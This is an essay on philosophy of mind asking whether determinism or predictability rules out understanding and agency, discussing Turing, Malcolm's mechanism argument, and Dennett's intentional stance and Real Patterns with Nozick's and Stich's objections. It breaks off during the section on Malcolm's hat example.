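# Does being predictable or determined rule out understanding? The argument, the replies and Dennett's intentional stance

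## What does the argument from predictability claim?

According to the argument from predictability, a system does not really understand anything or really act if laws or rules determine its behaviour or if somebody could predict it. People have used the argument against human beings, in the long dispute over free will, and against computers, since before the first one was completed. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned and never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

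In an everyday version of the argument, a woman pastes a clause from her lease into a chatbot, which explains it correctly and works out what it means for her deposit. Her brother says the chatbot doesn't understand the clause, because it only follows its program. She replies that his brain follows the laws of physics and chemistry, yet he still claims to understand leases.

Both positions seem to have some merit. Charles Taylor's essay *How is mechanism conceivable?* (online edition 2012) describes common sense as falling into an antinomy on nearly this question, with two opposed claims that both appear to rest on solid argument.

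Part of the trouble is that the word "follows" is ambiguous. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", which a person can have in mind and act on, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", which are laws of nature applied to a body. Laws of behaviour govern a person's brain, but the person does not consult them. A program is harder to classify. Turing introduced the digital computer by describing a human clerk who works through a book of rules and has no authority to deviate from it. In the machine, he replaced the book with a table of instructions held in the store, and added a control unit built to carry them out. The clerk's rule of conduct becomes much more like a law of behaviour in the machine. So the brother may mean that the chatbot resembles a clerk who copies without thinking, or that its circuits do what physics makes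 them do. His sister's reply addresses only the point about physics.

A defender of the argument could argue that people, unlike machines, have no complete set of rules. Turing agreed that nobody can write down rules of conduct for every situation, even at traffic lights. But he thought that no amount of observation would entitle us to conclude that there are no complete laws of behaviour.

### The terms

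Determinism is the thesis that a full description of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, logically entails every later state. Philosophers and physicists disagree on whether our world is deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* uses an example to explain why the thesis concerns the whole world and not single events. Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because the game is on and he feels thirsty. These immediate causes look more like good reasons than like a threat to his freedom. The claim that the state of the world in 1900 entails his trip to the fridge is much more alarming.

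A system is predictable if some observer, with given information and computing power, could work out in advance what it will do, whereas determinism is defined without reference to any observer.

A mechanistic explanation accounts for behaviour by physical causes and laws, without mentioning beliefs, desires or purposes. An explanation by reasons accounts for an action or a belief by what the agent wanted, believed or took as evidence. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, the philosopher Norman Malcolm (1968) compared the two using a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof. In the mechanistic explanation, an organism of structure S makes movement m whenever it is in neural state q. The man had that structure and was in that state, so he made that movement. In the explanation by reasons, a man who wants his hat back and believes that he must climb a ladder to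 get it will climb, provided nothing stands in the way. This man had that desire and that belief, and nothing stood in his way. Malcolm stressed that experiment could refute the neural law but not the principle about wanting, because if the man stayed on the ground with no physical or psychological obstacle, we would conclude that he didn't want his hat back.

An explanation can mention a belief without being an explanation by reasons. In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), Daniel Dennett compared two men who believed a gun was loaded. The belief caused one man to have a heart attack, while the other threw himself to the floor because of it. The belief made the second man's action reasonable, but it merely caused the first man's heart attack.

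Agency is the capacity to act rather than merely be moved, and the dispute is partly about what it requires. On Malcolm's account, "he opened the door" implies that the door opened, that he intended it to, and that he played a part in making it open. If a hidden motor unconnected to the knob opens the door just as he turns the knob, he didn't open the door, even if he thinks he did.

Understanding is a grasp of some content that shows in drawing its consequences, explaining it and applying it to new cases. An oral examiner probes for this to find out whether a student has learnt something, in Turing's phrase, "parrot fashion". Turing imagined an examiner questioning a candidate who has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the candidate says it wouldn't scan. Asked about "a winter's day", which would scan, the candidate says nobody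 wants to be compared to one. Turing was replying to Professor Jefferson, who demanded that a machine write its sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Whether answers of this quality are enough for understanding is disputed.

### Determined and predictable are different things

A famous passage by Pierre-Simon Laplace makes it easy to confuse predictability with determinism. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that can analyse all this information. Nothing in the future would be uncertain to it. But this imagined intelligence only illustrates determinism, which could be true even if nobody existed to do the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for human beings and other finite observers, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

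On a billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle, no friction and perfectly elastic collisions, the ball's starting position and direction fix its whole path. If the starting direction is changed very slightly, the straight walls do little to the difference, but each bounce off the obstacle magnifies it. If every bounce off the obstacle multiplied the error by ten, an error of a millionth of a degree would grow to a full degree in six bounces, and the two paths would soon be unrelated. The system is determined, but nobody measuring with real instruments can predict it for long. How unpredictable it looks also depends on how closely one watches. The ball's movement looks random if one records which quarter of the table it is in every 30 seconds, but not if one records its position to within two centimetres ten times a second.

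Suppose a die is so heavily loaded that it lands on six in 95 throws out of 100. Suppose also that real chance decides each throw, so that nothing in the earlier state of the world fixes the result, as the physics may well do for an ordinary die. Someone who always bets on six will still be right 95% of the time. The same strategy appears in a Nautilus article, where the best guess for a coin slightly biased towards heads is heads every time. The record of throws also takes little space to store. If the other five faces share the remaining 5% equally, an efficient code needs about 0.4 bits per throw, against 2.6 for a fair die.

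The loaded die is random only in the everyday sense that each throw happens by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* treats chance as a feature of the process that produces an outcome, and randomness as a feature of the sequence of outcomes. On the standard mathematical definition, a lopsided sequence isn't random, because it compresses well.

The digits of pi are the reverse case. They look haphazard to anyone who doesn't recognise them, yet no digit could have been different, and a short program can print as many as one likes. The philosopher Thomas Icard describes a sense in which an object is random to the extent that it has no short description. In that sense, the digits of pi only appear random. Turing noticed that if a computer took its "random" choices from these digits, an onlooker could not normally tell it from a computer that threw dice.

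What an observer can predict depends on what they know. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Someone with the program's text could work out the answer by hand, given enough time. Prediction in practice is what an observer can manage with the information, time and computing power available. Prediction in principle ignores those limits and covers whatever would follow from the full facts and the laws.

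Computers are unusually easy to predict in practice if you have the program and the starting state. They jump between clearly separate states, so small physical disturbances normally die out. Turing contrasted this with the universe at large, where shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He also granted that the nervous system is not a machine of this kind, and that a small error in estimating the size of one nerve impulse may lead to a large error in predicting the next. This difference in predictability is probably one source of the brother's confidence that the chatbot is different from him. If so, his confidence concerns prediction in practice, while his sister was talking about laws.

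Predictions also differ in what they are based on. One could predict a chess computer's next move from physical causes by following the energy through its circuits, which Dennett called a pointless and herculean labour that would nevertheless work in principle. One could also predict the move from reasons, by working out what a good move would be and expecting the computer to make it. Dennett distinguishes three "stances" for prediction, the physical, the design and the intentional, which rely respectively on a system's physics, its design and its presumed rationality. The man with the hat is predictable from both causes and reasons. A neurologist with a complete theory could forecast his climb, and so could a neighbour who saw the hat land on the roof, but only the neighbour's forecast uses what he wants. Calling someone predictable doesn't specify which kind of prediction is meant.

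### Mechanical causes leave no work for reasons

Three separate arguments can stand behind the brother's remark. The one that Malcolm developed, here called the displacement argument, turns on whether physical causes are complete. Dennett, who rejects it, illustrates its pull with a man who cannot or will not say the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a layman suspects a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre, and both explanations seem to collapse. In general form:

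1. Every movement a system makes has a complete mechanistic explanation, in which physical causes suffice for the movement.
2. If physical causes suffice for a movement, the system would have made it whatever it believed or wanted.
3. A belief or desire explains a movement only if the system would not have made the movement without it.
4. So beliefs and desires explain none of the system's movements.
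5. A system acts, or speaks with understanding, only if its beliefs and desires explain some of its movements.
6. So the system neither acts nor speaks with understanding.

The main dispute is over premise 2. Someone who thinks the man's intention is a state of his brain will say that without the intention, the physical cause would have been missing too. Malcolm considered and rejected that reply, but admitted in a postscript that he had not really proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible. Dennett denies outright that "the mechanistic displaces the purposive".

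Premise 1 is hypothetical when applied to people. Malcolm supposed a complete theory of human movement, but said that none existed. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Malcolm's Argument* takes it as obvious that the equivalent explanation is available for everything machines do, and concludes that no machine behaviour is autonomous action.

Prediction doesn't appear in the six steps, and they don't strictly depend on determinism either. Dennett points out that a mechanistic explanation with purely random gaps would seem to exclude reasons just as well.

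### No alternative, no act

What I will call nothing fancier than the no-alternative argument does need determinism.

 Watson sets out its standard form, which is about free will. Rewritten for acting and judging, it goes:

1. If determinism is true, the state of the world before an agent existed, with the laws of nature, fixes everything the agent does and every conclusion it reaches.
2. If earlier states and laws fix what an agent does or concludes, the agent could not have done or concluded otherwise.
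3. An agent acts, or judges, only if it could at least sometimes have done or concluded otherwise.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody acts and nobody judges.

Incompatibilists hold that determinism is inconsistent with agency or free will, and compatibilists deny this. Many compatibilists dispute premise 2. They read "she could have done otherwise" as "she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to", which can be true in a deterministic world. Their opponents answer that this helps only if she was also able to choose otherwise. Peter van Inwagen, an incompatibilist in Watson's collection, argues that she could have refrained only if she could have falsified the laws of nature or altered the past. Premise 3 is also in dispute. Watson refers to Harry Frankfurt for doubts about whether moral responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, and the premise as worded here requires that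 ability even simply to act or judge.

Malcolm also supports the part about judging, but he argues from intention rather than from alternatives. On his view, asserting something on rational grounds is an intentional act. If mechanism rules out intentional behaviour, then nobody, including the person who asserts mechanism, can assert anything on rational grounds.

### Once the rules are visible

The remaining argument, the exposed-rules argument, depends on what an observer can see. Turing met it when he described how a machine might do one of the things that people said no machine could do. The description made little impression, he found, because people think that the method, whatever it is, must be mechanical and so "really rather base". (Elsewhere he remarked that we see less intelligence in a system where we can predict it.) As premises:

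1. An observer who sees the rules by which a system works can account for everything it does without calling it intelligent.
2. If an observer can account for everything a system does without calling it intelligent, the system has no intelligence.
3. For any machine, some observer could see the rules by which it works.
4. So no machine is intelligent.

If brains work by laws that some observer could discover, the same argument applies to people. The disputed step here is premise 2, which infers what the system has from what an observer needs to say. Turing compared the mind to an onion. We find an operation of the mind that we can explain mechanically, decide that it is not the real mind, and strip it off like a skin, only to find another skin beneath. We may eventually reach the real mind, or we may come to a last skin with nothing in it. Someone who accepts premise 2 would say that in the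 second case there was never a mind. Turing said that in that case the whole mind is mechanical, though he offered the image as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim that it was a convincing argument.

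## How does the intentional stance work, and does it survive an observer who can predict every movement?

Dennett's account of belief can look like the exposed-rules argument in reverse. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that any system we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. But if people count as believers because treating them that way helps us predict them, do they still count as believers when an observer can predict them without it?

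### Three ways to predict an alarm clock

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do by working out what it consists of and what is acting on it, then applying the laws of physics. Laplace's intelligence would do this for the whole universe, and a cook does it when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Dennett calls it a dogma of the physical sciences that this method always works in principle.

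Someone taking the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at the setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method is reliable only while the clock works properly. If somebody pumps it full of liquid helium, one has to go back to physics to predict what it will do. Dennett also applies the design stance to hearts, kidneys and stamens, where evolution takes the place of a designer.

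The intentional stance adds the assumption that the thing is rational. The distinction between it and the design stance isn't very sharp. In notes written before Dennett's essay was published (*Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, 1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that the intentional stance might be a case of the design stance, because a system that achieves its goals with limited information and computing power has to be built roughly as the intentional stance describes. He also noticed that we don't always need physics to predict what a malfunctioning thing will do. If you see that an alarm clock is running slow, you can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it has gears or transistors.

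### Which beliefs, and which desires

To use the intentional stance, an observer treats the thing as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever would further those desires in light of those beliefs.

Dennett's working rule for the beliefs a system ought to have is to attribute to it all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A man who sat awake in a room while somebody loaded a gun will have trouble persuading anyone that he didn't know it was loaded. He could easily have worked out the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, but he probably doesn't know it because he had no interest in it.

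The rule attributes slightly too many beliefs to people, since we forget things, and it attributes no false ones. Dennett replies that a false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. Someone who mistakenly believes there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. Something must have introduced the error, perhaps an illusion or a lie.

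We attribute to people basic desires for survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. We also attribute desires for whatever they believe is good for them, and for the best means to other things they want. Very specific desires usually need language. We wouldn't credit a silent stranger with wanting a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but we would if he ordered it.

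Suppose a colleague has left for the station, and her phone is still on her desk. She has caught the same train for years, so she knows when it leaves. She always puts the phone in her bag, so she believes, falsely, that it is there. She wants to get home and to have her phone. We would naturally predict that she will walk on until she reaches for it, then turn back if there is time. This assumes that she is rational enough to see that a phone she can't find may still be at the office. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the case requires. The predictor only has to assume that she draws the conclusions that matter for what she is doing, and can ignore the infinitely many others that follow from her beliefs.

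### Half a dozen chess moves, and one lectern

The intentional stance often narrows down what will happen without settling it. A chess player typically has many legal moves, but Dennett thinks perhaps half a dozen are sensible. An observer who asks what a rational player would do can rule out the rest. If forty moves are legal and the player picks one of six sensible ones, a random guess among those six is right one time in six, compared with one time in forty for a guess among all the legal moves.

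Nobody can use the intentional stance to predict a stock trader's exact purchases or the exact words of a politician's speech, but we may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions against his party. We can also chain these less specific predictions together. Dennett imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Although this would be unprecedented, we can predict that the President will confer with the Cabinet and relieve him of his duties, that there will be a news conference and editorials about it, and that people will write letters to the editor about the editorials. No practical extension of physics or biology that Dennett can imagine would predict this sequence under any description.

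One accurate prediction from the intentional stance isn't enough to make something an intentional system, because by that test everything would be one. Dennett's example was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. He treated it as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would predict that such an agent will stay put, and the lectern does.

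Dennett's main reason for excluding the lectern is that attributing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict before. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we tailored the beliefs to fit. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*) wanted a stricter doctrine. On his "unity condition", intentional concepts are legitimate only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have little in common. Because a lectern just stands still, there are hardly any episodes to bring together.

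Dennett is less strict about simple systems. He includes clams, treats a thermostat as a minimal case, and repeats an electrician's advice that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking second best. He thinks any attempt to separate things that really have beliefs from things it is merely useful to treat as if they did would either go on for ever or end by fiat. But he later tightened the definition. *Intentional Systems* (1971) concerned systems whose behaviour we can "at least sometimes" explain and predict by treating them as having beliefs and desires, whereas by 1981 the predictions had to be reliable and voluminous, a test lightning presumably fails.

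### The Martians

The reason for excluding the lectern is a problem because it depends on what *we* already knew. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem by imagining Martians who find us as simple as clever engineers find thermostats. They see Wall Street as vast clouds of subatomic particles, and know enough physics to predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will appear on the tape labelled "Closing Dow Jones Industrial Average". They never treat anyone as believing or wanting anything, and doing so would not improve their predictions. By the standard that excluded the lectern, a stockbroker seems not to be a believer from the Martians' point of view, so whether he is one would depend on how clever his observers are.

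Dennett replies with the example of a broker who decides to order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict the exact motions of his fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he speaks. But indefinitely many other motions, including other people's, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett says, they have missed a real pattern in the world. He compares this to failing to understand an engine because you don't realise that a variety of devices would fit the spark plug's socket without changing how the engine performs.

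Using physics alone, the Martians could calculate what would have happened if the broker had used another finger, or if another broker had made the call, and notice that the market closed at the same figure. The French philosopher Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, asks why beings who can predict all the movements would be missing anything. They would miss no event, but they would have to work out which variations belong together. A telephone call, a note and a nod to a clerk may all be orders for 500 shares, while the same call with one word changed is an order for something else. Physically, the two calls are nearly identical and the note is very different from both. Martians who learnt to sort these cases correctly would have found the pattern, whatever they called it.

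Dennett then sets one of the Martians against an Earthling in a predicting contest. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. Her side of the conversation makes it clear that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive, and that two human beings will get out, one of them holding a paper bag containing a bottle of alcoholic fluid. The Martian makes the same prediction, but to do so he has to calculate, among much else, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid hitting another vehicle, whose course he has plotted over hundreds of metres. The Earthling's success looks like magic to him, because he can't see how the Earthling knew that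 the human being who got out at the shop would get back in.

The Earthling needs so little information because the result doesn't depend on most of what the Martian calculated. If a road had been closed, the driver would probably have taken another, and if the first shop had been out of wine, he might have tried a second. The Martian knows the path the car will take, but unless he sees the pattern, he doesn't know how hard it would have been to stop the car from arriving.

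Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. A Martian who competes with an Earthling is already treating him as someone who believes his own prediction and wants to win. Dennett fixes this by having the Earthling learn Martian and disguise himself as a Martian. A member of his audience in Oxford then objected that if the Martian's calculations cover the disguised Earthling too, he will have predicted the signals in which the Earthling announces his forecast, so the forecast won't surprise him. Dennett agrees, but says the Martian would still be baffled that this "chunk of mechanism" produced a true sentence with access to almost none of the facts that the Martian himself had needed.

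This flaw leads to the last part of Dennett's reply, which is that beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate must take the intentional stance towards themselves. A Martian checking his arithmetic, for example, wants to know whether he should believe the answer. So the Martians may fail to see *us* as believers, but they must have the concept of belief. (Dennett can't see why we would call beings intelligent if they never observed, theorised, predicted or communicated.) Dennett's argument shows that a world with such predictors contains believers, but not that we are among them, because someone can have the concept of belief and rightly refuse to apply it to a lectern. The case that we are believers depends on the broker example and on whether the pattern the Martians overlook is real.

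### How many bits a pattern saves

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses six printed frames of dots to make "really there" precise. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. In every row a program prints ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so a clean frame shows five black squares. Dennett calls this pattern bar code. He adds different amounts of random noise to the printing. In some frames the squares are still obvious, but in one nobody could tell there had ever been a pattern.

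Suppose you want to send someone an exact copy of a frame. You could say whether each dot is black or white. At one bit per dot this takes 900 bits, and it works for any frame. Dennett calls this the bit map. You could instead say that the frame is bar code and list the exceptions. On his definition, a real pattern exists in the data if some description is more efficient than the bit map. He takes the idea from Gregory Chaitin, who defined randomness as the lack of any shorter description.

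Dennett gives no lengths apart from the 900, but they are easy to work out. Suppose that noise flips each dot independently with probability p. Someone who knows the bar code needs to learn only which dots have flipped, and the smallest average number of bits per dot that any code can achieve for this is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

At 25% noise, the first term is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the second is 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.311. Each dot therefore needs about 0.811 bits, and the frame needs about 730. A more naive sender would list the positions of the flipped dots, which takes ten bits per flipped dot because each position is a number between 1 and 900.

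| Noise | Flipped dots, on average | Bits with an ideal code | Bits for a naive list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 90 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 2,250 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 4,500 |

These figures cover only the noise, and describing the bar code itself takes a few more bits. Even without those bits, the naive list saves nothing at 10%, and at 25% it is two and a half times as long as the bit map. This is a little awkward for Dennett, who explains his test with such a list and counts two frames with 25% noise as bar code. Those frames still pass his test because the ideal code saves about 170 bits out of 900, minus the bits needed to describe the bar code. This also explains why his definition says a pattern is real "whether or not anyone can concoct" the efficient description. Somebody who knew only how to make lists would wrongly conclude that the 25% frames had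 no pattern. At 50%, no code saves any bits, so even the person who wrote the program gains nothing by mentioning bar code, and Dennett is reluctant to say that an indiscernible pattern is still there.

Giving each frame a short name, such as "F", doesn't get around the test. Dennett points out that the names would have to belong to a general system, and a system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame needs names up to 900 bits long. The test also doesn't depend on whether anyone can see the pattern. If you translate a noisy frame into hexadecimal digits, with four dots to a digit, the result looks random because groups of four don't line up with groups of ten, but it can still be compressed by the same number of bits.

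The dots example also helps explain why the lectern is excluded. "It stays where it is" describes everything the lectern does, so adding a belief and a desire only makes the description longer. This is as true for a Martian as for us, so excluding the lectern need not depend on what we happened to know. With the broker, "he orders 500 shares" covers the call, the note and the nod, and lets you predict what the clerk is likely to do next.

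The analogy is limited because nobody has counted the bits in a person's behaviour, and a description in terms of beliefs never reproduces that behaviour exactly. Dennett allows for inexact copies. Sometimes we care about every exception, sometimes only about how much noise there is, and sometimes we ignore the noise, as when we want to know what order someone placed but not how their fingers moved.

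A more serious worry is that the Martians also have a compact description. If the world is deterministic, they need only its state at one moment and the laws of nature, and mentioning beliefs would not make that description any shorter. But under Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the bit map, even if a still shorter one exists, so the physical and intentional patterns can both be real. The intentional description mostly saves computation compared with the physical one.

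His example from John Horton Conway's Game of Life shows how large that saving could be. Each cell of a grid is on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. That rule is the whole physics of this world, and anyone who applies it can predict every cell perfectly, which puts us in the Martians' position. Some arrangements, called gliders, travel across the grid, and with enough gliders and other parts one could in principle build a universal computer. William Poundstone, who wrote a book on the game, calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre square, the screen would be three kilometres across.

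Suppose the machine runs a chess program that plays against itself. To predict what comes next, one could calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or work out White's best move. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly and stray debris may break the machine. But it would be strange to conclude that the pattern contains no chess because somebody could have calculated every cell. This seems to work as a reply to Nozick, because perfect physical prediction doesn't remove the chess pattern or make it less useful to anyone who can't do the calculation.

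### Is belief relative to the observer?

Dennett is often read as treating the stance as a convenient way of talking that implies nothing about what is real. His own writing gives this reading some support. Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), an essay first published before *Real Patterns*, quotes a 1978 passage in which the success of the stance is to be settled pragmatically, "without reference to whether the object *really* has beliefs". It also quotes Dennett's description of beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action.

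In *True Believers*, Dennett admits he had sometimes invited that reading and says he wants to discourage it. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed if we did is "perfectly objective". Since he thinks being a believer consists in being a system on which the stance succeeds, people really do have beliefs. The Martians' indifference doesn't change how well the stance would work if they tried it.

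Dennett usually compares a belief to a centre of gravity, which is a mathematical point and not a particle inside the object. *Real Patterns* contrasts this with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but there is no reason to take it seriously, since it doesn't help predict or explain anything. Peter Smith and Fred Dretske both objected to the comparison, Smith because he thought centres of gravity were useful fictions and Dretske because he thought they were real.

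Observers do matter in one respect, because two of them can successfully use different patterns to predict the same data. Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on a series of dots. Jones uses a plain bar code pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors, but his predictions take much more work. Both can get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of them has found the real pattern.

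Dennett then applies this to a person. Jones and Brown each have a scheme of beliefs and desires for a woman called Ella. The schemes mostly agree, and where they differ, sometimes one predicts better and sometimes the other does. Suppose Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does. Dennett denies that this must show Brown had identified her real beliefs. Jones may put his failure down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If the two schemes predict equally well over the long run, there may be no deeper fact about which of them describes her beliefs correctly.

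Dennett's ally Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett calls the analogy flawed because readings on the two scales never lead to different predictions, whereas Jones and Brown disagree about whether Ella will live.

This is the hardest part of the position to accept, because the last moments before Ella's death would seem to show that Brown was right. Dennett grants that the evidence would then favor Brown, but he says that anyone who had looked for such details earlier would have dropped to the design or physical stance. This seems too quick, because some of the evidence might be letters or preparations, which an ordinary observer would interpret from the intentional stance. He does accept that such evidence can refute an interpretation. If Jones had to claim that Ella mistook the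 bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, his scheme would be hard to defend. So the indeterminacy arises only where everything we could learn from the intentional stance supports both schemes equally well. In *True Believers* he called radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings.

Belief is therefore relative to the observer in a limited way. Observers with different purposes may choose different patterns when several are equally good, but no observer can make a pattern appear or disappear by being clever.

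### Does usefulness establish reality?

A realist may feel that this still leaves too much to usefulness. Engel asks whether the usefulness that separates centres of gravity from sock centres consists in predicting successfully or in fitting some independent reality. If it is only the first, we are no closer to realism. He also discusses John Haugeland's worry about what is real in a pattern. Nobody doubts that the dots are real, or the birds in a flock, but the "V" we see in the flock might belong to our way of seeing it. Engel thinks Dennett can answer Haugeland's worry, because Dennett's test is whether a pattern is recognisable in principle, and a series can be compressible even if nobody has noticed.

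Dennett imagines Richard Rorty objecting that people may simply agree about each other's beliefs and then congratulate themselves on their success. He answers that astrology's followers also share an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others. We can also test attributions of belief by changing things, and agreement alone doesn't explain the results. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a New York restaurant window will draw a crowd more reliably than the same sign in Tokyo, and changing the sign's meaning will make more difference than changing its colour or typeface.

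On Jerry Fodor's stronger view, as Dennett describes it, beliefs are real only if the pattern we dimly see in behaviour also exists, with less noise, as a pattern of structures in the brain. These structures would be sentences in a language of thought. Behaviour would then resemble the frames of dots, in which a perfectly regular process produced the bar code and noise came in afterwards.

Dennett regards the claim that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour as confirmed beyond serious doubt. He separates it from a second claim, that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. In 1981 he thought some version of the second claim would prove correct, given enough latitude, but he insisted that one could doubt it without doubting the first.

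He later made another set of frames to show how this could be. He scattered black dots around five centres, thickly near the middle and thinly further out. Then he placed a small window at random on the frame, gave all the dots inside it the majority colour, and did this over and over. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step in the process specified a sharp edge. Dennett and Paul Churchland suspect that language does something similar to belief. What goes on in the brain may be much less definite than the sentences in which people have to express it. (Dennett imagines a waiter who takes an order for baked beans and asks how many.)

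This shows that Fodor's kind of explanation isn't the only possible one, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, and the realists' complaint seems fair on that point. Engel argues that if patterns of belief correspond systematically to physical patterns, we should expect laws connecting them, and that without such laws the correspondence looks like a coincidence. McCarthy also found Dennett's justification perhaps "overly pragmatist" and wanted more analysis of how a physical system represents beliefs. But he added that most of this analysis would be compatible with the ancient Greek belief that thinking took place in the liver.

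Churchland draws a different conclusion from the gap between beliefs and the brain. He expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that we will give up belief and desire, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett agrees that a sufficiently detailed neuroscience would predict more of what we now treat as noise. But in the limit this means going back to the bit map, which would require more computation than hardly anyone could manage. He offers to discuss odds with anyone who wants to bet that a better general-purpose system will be found.

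### Bad sums and remote control

Stich objects to the assumption that the system is rational. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, he supposes that the boy isn't yet good at doing sums in his head, not that the boy thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him out of two cents. We often explain mistakes this way, as when we say that an astronaut sent his craft into a spin because he miscalculated a setting or forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. But it makes no sense to say that an ideally rational system miscalculated or forgot. If beliefs are what we attribute to ideally rational systems, Stich argues, we can't describe our own mistakes, and psychologists can't study errors in reasoning.

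Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. The first is to keep the ideal of rationality and accept that descriptions in terms of belief no longer apply where someone falls short of it. Dennett once compared building a permitted level of error into a theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves. The second, which Stich prefers, is to start from the ideal and correct it using what we have learnt about how people actually think. Dennett later accepted that we do this, but insisted that the corrections rest on a framework of norms.

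The frames of dots let Dennett put the second reply better than he could when Stich was writing. Mistakes can be exceptions to a pattern of rational behaviour, and the pattern can still be real. But the boy's mistakes aren't just noise. A teacher could use what the boy believes and has not yet learnt to predict which sums he will get wrong, much as Brown found regularities in what Jones had ignored. The best pattern may therefore already include characteristic mistakes, and it is no longer obvious why perfect rationality should be the starting point. Stich proposes that we compare other people with ourselves instead. This would explain why familiar errors cause no difficulty, while a person whose inferences are very unlike ours is hard to describe. He also doubts that we know what a system "ought" to believe, such as whether a frog should believe that there is an insect to its right or merely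 that there is food.

None of this makes the Martians' predictions a reason to deny that people have beliefs. Stich's last objection uses a different Martian example. Dennett had admitted, in a reply to him, that our views about believers and moral agents would be upset if we found out that some "people" were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich asks why, since the puppets' behaviour would be as predictable from the intentional stance as ever, and by Dennett's definition they would still be believers. If we wouldn't count them as believers, our concept of belief must involve more than predicting behaviour successfully.

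A defender of Dennett could say that the pattern is real but belongs to a larger system, the puppet together with its operators, just as a dummy's jokes are the ventriloquist's. That seems right. But Dennett's definition is only about predicting a system's behaviour, and we can't tell from the puppet's behaviour alone where the system ends. We would have to look for the causes of its movements to discover the operators.

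## If physical causes explain a belief or an action, is there any work left for reasons?

We stop treating the Martians' puppet as an agent once we find out what moves it. Malcolm thought a complete account of what moves an ordinary person would have the same effect, even though the causes lie inside the person's body. He argued this first about actions, then applied the argument to anyone who asserts that mechanism is true.

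### The hat on the roof

Malcolm's imagined theory treats the human body as "as complete a causal system as is a gasoline engine". It explains and predicts every movement except those produced by an outside force, as when somebody lifts your arm for you. When a man climbs a ladder to get his hat, the theory explains each muscle contraction by the earlier state of his nervous system. Malcolm concludes that the man would have climbed in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat, or even to climb, so his purpose does not explain his movements.

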